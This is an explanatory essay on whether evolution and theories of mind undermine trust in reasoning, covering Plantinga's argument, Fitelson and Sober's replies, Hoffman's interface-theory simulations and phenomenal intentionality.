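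Even if meanings do affect behaviour, Plantinga thought that false beliefs could be as useful as true ones. He imagined Paul, a prehistoric man who would like a tiger to eat him. Whenever Paul sees a tiger, he thinks it is unlikely to eat him and runs off to look for another, so his desire and false belief together keep him alive.

Plantinga restated the argument in 2011, concentrating on the possibility that a belief's meaning has no effect on behavior. He thought each belief would then be about as likely to be false as true. Suppose someone has ten such beliefs, and whether one is true doesn't change the odds for the others. At least eight are true in 56 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations of true and false, a chance of about 5.5%. For a hundred such beliefs, the chance that at least eighty are true is less than one in a billion.

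The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Chance that each belief is true | How the beliefs are related | Chance that at least eight of ten are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Independent | 5.5% |
| 50% | Five pairs, each both true or both false | 18.8% |
| 50% | All true or all false | 50% |
| 70% | Independent | 38% |
| 90% | Independent | 93% |

Real beliefs are not independent. Someone who sees correctly where the river is will probably be right about the bridge too. But naturalists still need a reason to reject the assumption that each belief has a 50% chance of being true, because under that assumption only half will be true on average, whether or not the beliefs are independent.

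### What ties meaning to truth

Naturalists can say that what a belief means depends partly on what it responds to and what it causes. Suppose a brain state makes a traveller walk north whenever she wants water. It would be more natural to call this state the belief that water is to the north than the belief that it is to the south. If there is water to the north, the belief is true and helps her survive. Law (2012) argues in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* that if meaning and behaviour are linked in this way, selection will favour true beliefs even if their meaning has no effects of its own.

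This reply works well for beliefs about water and tigers, but it gives less support to beliefs about quantum mechanics, since our ancestors did not need to be right about that to survive. Fitelson and Sober similarly expect evolution to have made people more reliable about practical matters than about philosophy, theology and theoretical science. A naturalist can say that physicists compensate by building on simple observations and calculations that many people can check.

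Plantinga also imagined people who think of every tree as a "witch-tree". They would act just as successfully as we do, though their beliefs would be false. Fitelson and Sober reply that selection can act only on variants that occur. Machine guns would have helped zebras against lions, but zebras did not evolve them because that variant never arose. We would need evidence that our ancestors had complete systems of useful false beliefs for selection to act on. Even people who believe in witch-trees would be right about where the trees are and how tall they are.

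If two beliefs lead to exactly the same behaviour, selection will not favour the true one. But Fitelson and Sober point out that it doesn't follow that true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones. A low barometer reading is evidence of rain, even though it adds nothing if we already know that a storm is coming. In the same way, true beliefs could have an advantage because they produce useful behaviour more often.

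Fitelson and Sober also deny that a low probability in line 1 would be enough to undermine *R*. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds is only 1 in 52, but someone who draws it should not conclude from this that the deck is abnormal. She can see the card, and a naturalist may likewise have other evidence that her mind is reliable. In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) admitted a mistake in a separate, preliminary argument that naturalism and evolution are probably not both true, but said the main argument was unaffected.

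The comparison with cards is too favourable to naturalists. A person who sees the seven of diamonds has no reason to doubt her eyes, but someone who thought her whole mind was probably unreliable would have to use that same mind to examine any further evidence. Naturalists therefore do better to reject line 1, and the link between meaning and behaviour is a good reason to reject it.

### Whether fitness beats truth

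The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks natural selection works against accurate perception. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, simulated animals competing for territories that hold from 1 to 100 units of a resource. In one version, a middling amount is best and too little or too much is bad, as with salt. Pairs of animals choose among three territories, and the better a strategy does, the larger its share of the next generation.

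Animals with the "truth" strategy see the exact amount in each territory. "Critical realists" see only three colours, which divide the amounts into low, medium and high. "Interface" animals also see three colours, but the colours show how good a territory is, so very small and very large amounts can look the same. Hoffman compares this to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide what is going on inside. Handling information uses energy, which the researchers subtract from the payoff. These are the average payoffs against an interface animal.

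| Strategy | Information is free | Information costs "truth" 10% of its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Critical realist | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Interface | 61.8 | 61.4 |

When gathering information doesn't reduce an animal's payoff, the "truth" strategy wins. The interface strategy wins once gathering information reduces the expected payoff of "truth" by more than about 4%, or 0.5% when each territory has thirty kinds of resource. Critical realists, which are closer to what most vision scientists think humans are, died out in these simulations whenever interface animals were present. Mark and colleagues claim only that selection can eliminate true perceptions.

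The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects, in a comment published by Leiter Reports (2019), that the winners also perceive something accurately, namely the payoffs. This matters for the argument about reasoning because an animal that correctly sees that a territory is good for it has a true belief, though not one about quantities.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, presents a theorem that does not depend on the resources needed to gather information. The paper illustrates it with an animal that must choose between two sensory signals, each of which might come from any of three foods.

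| Food | How common it is | Chance that it gives signal 1 | Chance that it gives signal 2 | Value to the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Signal 1 most probably comes from B, and signal 2 from C. The "truth" strategy uses only these best guesses. Since B is worth more than C, it selects signal 1, which has an average value of 5. The "fitness" strategy compares the signals' average values across all possible sources. Signal 2 comes from A with probability 1/5, B with 1/5 and C with 3/5, so its average value is 20/5 + 4/5 + 9/5 = 6.6. The "fitness" strategy therefore selects signal 2 and gets a higher value on average.

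The example is correct, but the strategies' names are misleading. The "fitness" strategy works only because it uses the true probabilities of the three foods, while the "truth" strategy ignores most of this information. An animal that cared about the truth could believe that signal 2 probably means C but has a one in five chance of meaning A, and it would then make the better choice. So the example shows that acting on one's best guess and ignoring the chance of being wrong is a mistake, not that accurate information is useless.

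According to the theorem, if an animal has *n* possible perceptions, the "fitness" strategy strictly beats the "truth" strategy with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), or 98% for 101 perceptions. But the proof treats the perceptions that the two strategies rank highest as unrelated. In most real environments, an animal can infer a good deal about how valuable a thing is likely to be from what it probably is.

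Animals also have more than one use for what they see. A frog may need moderately salty water for its eggs but find the best food in fresh water. If moderate salt looks green and every other level looks red, the frog will know where to lay its eggs but not where to eat. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, using simulated animals that saw eleven quantities in two colours. Each simulation ran for 1,500 generations.

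When the animals had only one task, perception that did not follow the order of the quantities became dominant in 92% of runs. Perception that did follow the order became dominant in most runs with 200 tasks, and in 97% with 2,000. This accuracy is modest, since showing smaller amounts in one colour and larger amounts in another was enough to count as following the order. The result also assumes that how things look cannot change to suit each new goal, which seems roughly right for people, since an apple doesn't look completely different when someone decides to throw it instead of eating it.

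More recent work suggests that both sides are partly right. *Between Interface and Truth*, a 2026 preprint, argues that selection preserves exactly the differences in the world that an animal's tasks require. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) examine a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. An animal that has to know the first digit always succeeds if it can tell the first two states from the last two, which takes one bit of information. If it instead confuses 00 with 10 but recognises the other two states, it has more information, 1.5 bits on average, but is right only 75% of the time, because success depends on which differences it perceives rather than how many.

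Hoffman goes much further and suggests that space, time and physical objects are only icons. This creates a problem for him, because the evidence for evolution comes from fossils, animals and DNA. In *Objects of consciousness*, he and Chetan Prakash reply that evolution is fundamentally an abstract process of variation, selection and retention, which could occur in a very different reality. But if fossils and DNA are only icons, it is unclear what evidence we have that human perception came from such a process.

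A critic of Hoffman and his colleagues' interface theory of perception said that if the theory were true, we could never know it. Their reply, given in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, is that no scientific theory can be proved true. That misses the point, because most theories, unlike theirs, do not cast doubt on their own evidence.

### If meaning depends on experience

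The arguments so far have not involved qualia. If beliefs get their meaning from what they respond to and what they cause, someone could reason well even if reasoning didn't feel like anything. But some philosophers think that what a thought is about depends at least partly on what it is like to think it. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended this view in 2002 and called it phenomenal intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something.

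One reason to believe that thoughts get their meaning from conscious experience is that their causes may not settle what they are about. Whenever a rabbit causes someone to have a thought, some attached rabbit parts cause it too. Yet she seems to know that she is thinking about a rabbit and not a collection of rabbit parts. Supporters say that what it is like to think about a rabbit differs from what it is like to think about rabbit parts. Others doubt that thoughts have distinctive qualia, or think that how she goes on to use the thought settles what it is about. The view also has to account for beliefs people hold while not experiencing anything related to them, as when a sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France. Supporters usually say that such beliefs get their meaning from the conscious thoughts she would have if she considered the question.

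If phenomenal intentionality is true, epiphenomenalists have a larger problem than how they know about their own pains.

1. What a thought means depends on the experience of having it.
2. Experiences have no physical effects.
3. So the part of a thought's meaning that depends on experience has no physical effects.
4. So people would say and write the same things if that part were different or missing.

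Suppose a mathematician writes a proof, and her zombie twin writes the same proof without understanding it. On this view, the mathematician's own understanding did nothing to produce what she wrote. Her proof may still be good, since her brain could be as reliable as a calculator. But the view casts doubt on the reliability of her conscious thoughts, because the laws of nature might have paired the same brain activity with unrelated thoughts, and she would still have written and defended the proof.

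Law's reply does not help here, because it requires a link between what a thought means and what it makes someone do. The epiphenomenalist has to say that the laws happen to pair brain states with suitable thoughts, which extends the coincidence that troubled Pautz from feelings to reasoning. The epiphenomenalist can avoid this by denying that meaning depends on experience. Those who think that experiences are brain states, or act on the brain, can accept phenomenal intentionality without this problem.

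### Whether the error would spread to physics

Illusionists think people are deeply mistaken about their own experience. This might seem to endanger the science that illusionists rely on, because when a physicist observes a thermometer, the observation appears to involve experiencing it. In the fifth century BC, Democritus had already imagined the senses complaining that the mind takes its evidence from them and then tries to overthrow them.

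An illusionist can answer that the belief "the thermometer reads 20 degrees" does not depend on any belief about qualia. It is reliable if the physicist's brain responds differently to readings of 20 and 21 and she uses the difference correctly. A driver who wrongly thinks there is petrol inside her fuel gauge can still tell when the tank is nearly empty. Schwarz's robot uses its labels to learn a ball's colour even though, on his view, no fact makes the labels true.

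We can also check observations in ways that we cannot check introspection. Someone who misreads a thermometer can look again, ask a colleague or use another instrument. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* objects that people read their instruments with the same senses they are trying to check, so when a light meter agrees with how bright a room looks, this may show only that two kinds of perception agree. But a blind physicist with a talking light meter would get the same result, as would someone who looked at a printed reading a week later. Their errors are very unlikely to always match, so the agreement is good evidence that physics describes the structure of the world correctly, though it doesn't show what matter is in itself.

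A harder question for the illusionist is why she trusts logic and arithmetic. If people can be wrong about something as obvious as the feel of pain, the obviousness of 2 − 1 = 1 may be weak evidence that it is true. She can reply that the two beliefs have different explanations. Suppose two lions go into a cave and one comes out. An animal that concludes the cave is empty may go in and be killed, and we can't explain its death without mentioning the lion still inside. On her view, we can explain why people believe in qualia without mentioning qualia. This is a good answer for simple arithmetic, but it is harder to give for the abstract mathematics that physicists use.

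### Whether a non-physical mind would do better

The main positions differ in how they let a person's understanding of her reasons affect what she concludes.

| Position | How understanding affects conclusions | Main danger to trust in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Understanding is a state with the right causes and effects | Causal roles may not settle what a thought means |
| Identity theory | Understanding is a brain state | The state may have its effects because of its chemistry, whatever it means |
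| Illusionism | As for functionalists, without qualia | The error about experience must not spread |
| Epiphenomenalism, if meaning comes from causes | The brain does the reasoning | Only beliefs about experience are at risk |
| Epiphenomenalism, if meaning comes from experience | It does not affect what anyone says or does | Conscious thoughts match the brain's reasoning only by luck |
| Interactionism | Non-physical thoughts act on the brain | There is no sign of such an effect in the brain |
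| Russellian monism | Experience is the inner nature of the brain's reasoning | Something without experience might have done the same work |

Functionalists can best answer Plantinga because they define a belief partly by the behaviour it causes. Identity theorists can give the same answer if they accept that a brain state's meaning depends on its causes and effects. Epiphenomenalism casts doubt on reasoning in general only when combined with phenomenal intentionality.

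Lewis thought reason must come from outside nature. A non-physical mind that acted on the brain would let a person's understanding move her hand as she wrote a proof. But such a mind could also be gullible or mad, so we would still have to ask why its thoughts followed good reasons. Anscombe's question about how grounds are connected with beliefs applies to it as much as to a brain. Natural selection would not provide a better answer, because it would still favour such minds only for the behaviour they caused.

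Plantinga answers that God made human minds capable of knowledge. If we already know that such a God exists, we have a good reason to trust our minds. But as Fitelson and Sober point out, theists have to use their own reasoning to conclude that God exists and does not deceive them, so they are no better able than naturalists to answer someone who doubts all reasoning. Fitelson and Sober add that psychologists have found systematic errors in how people reason, and they doubt that Plantinga's theism would have led anyone to expect these errors.
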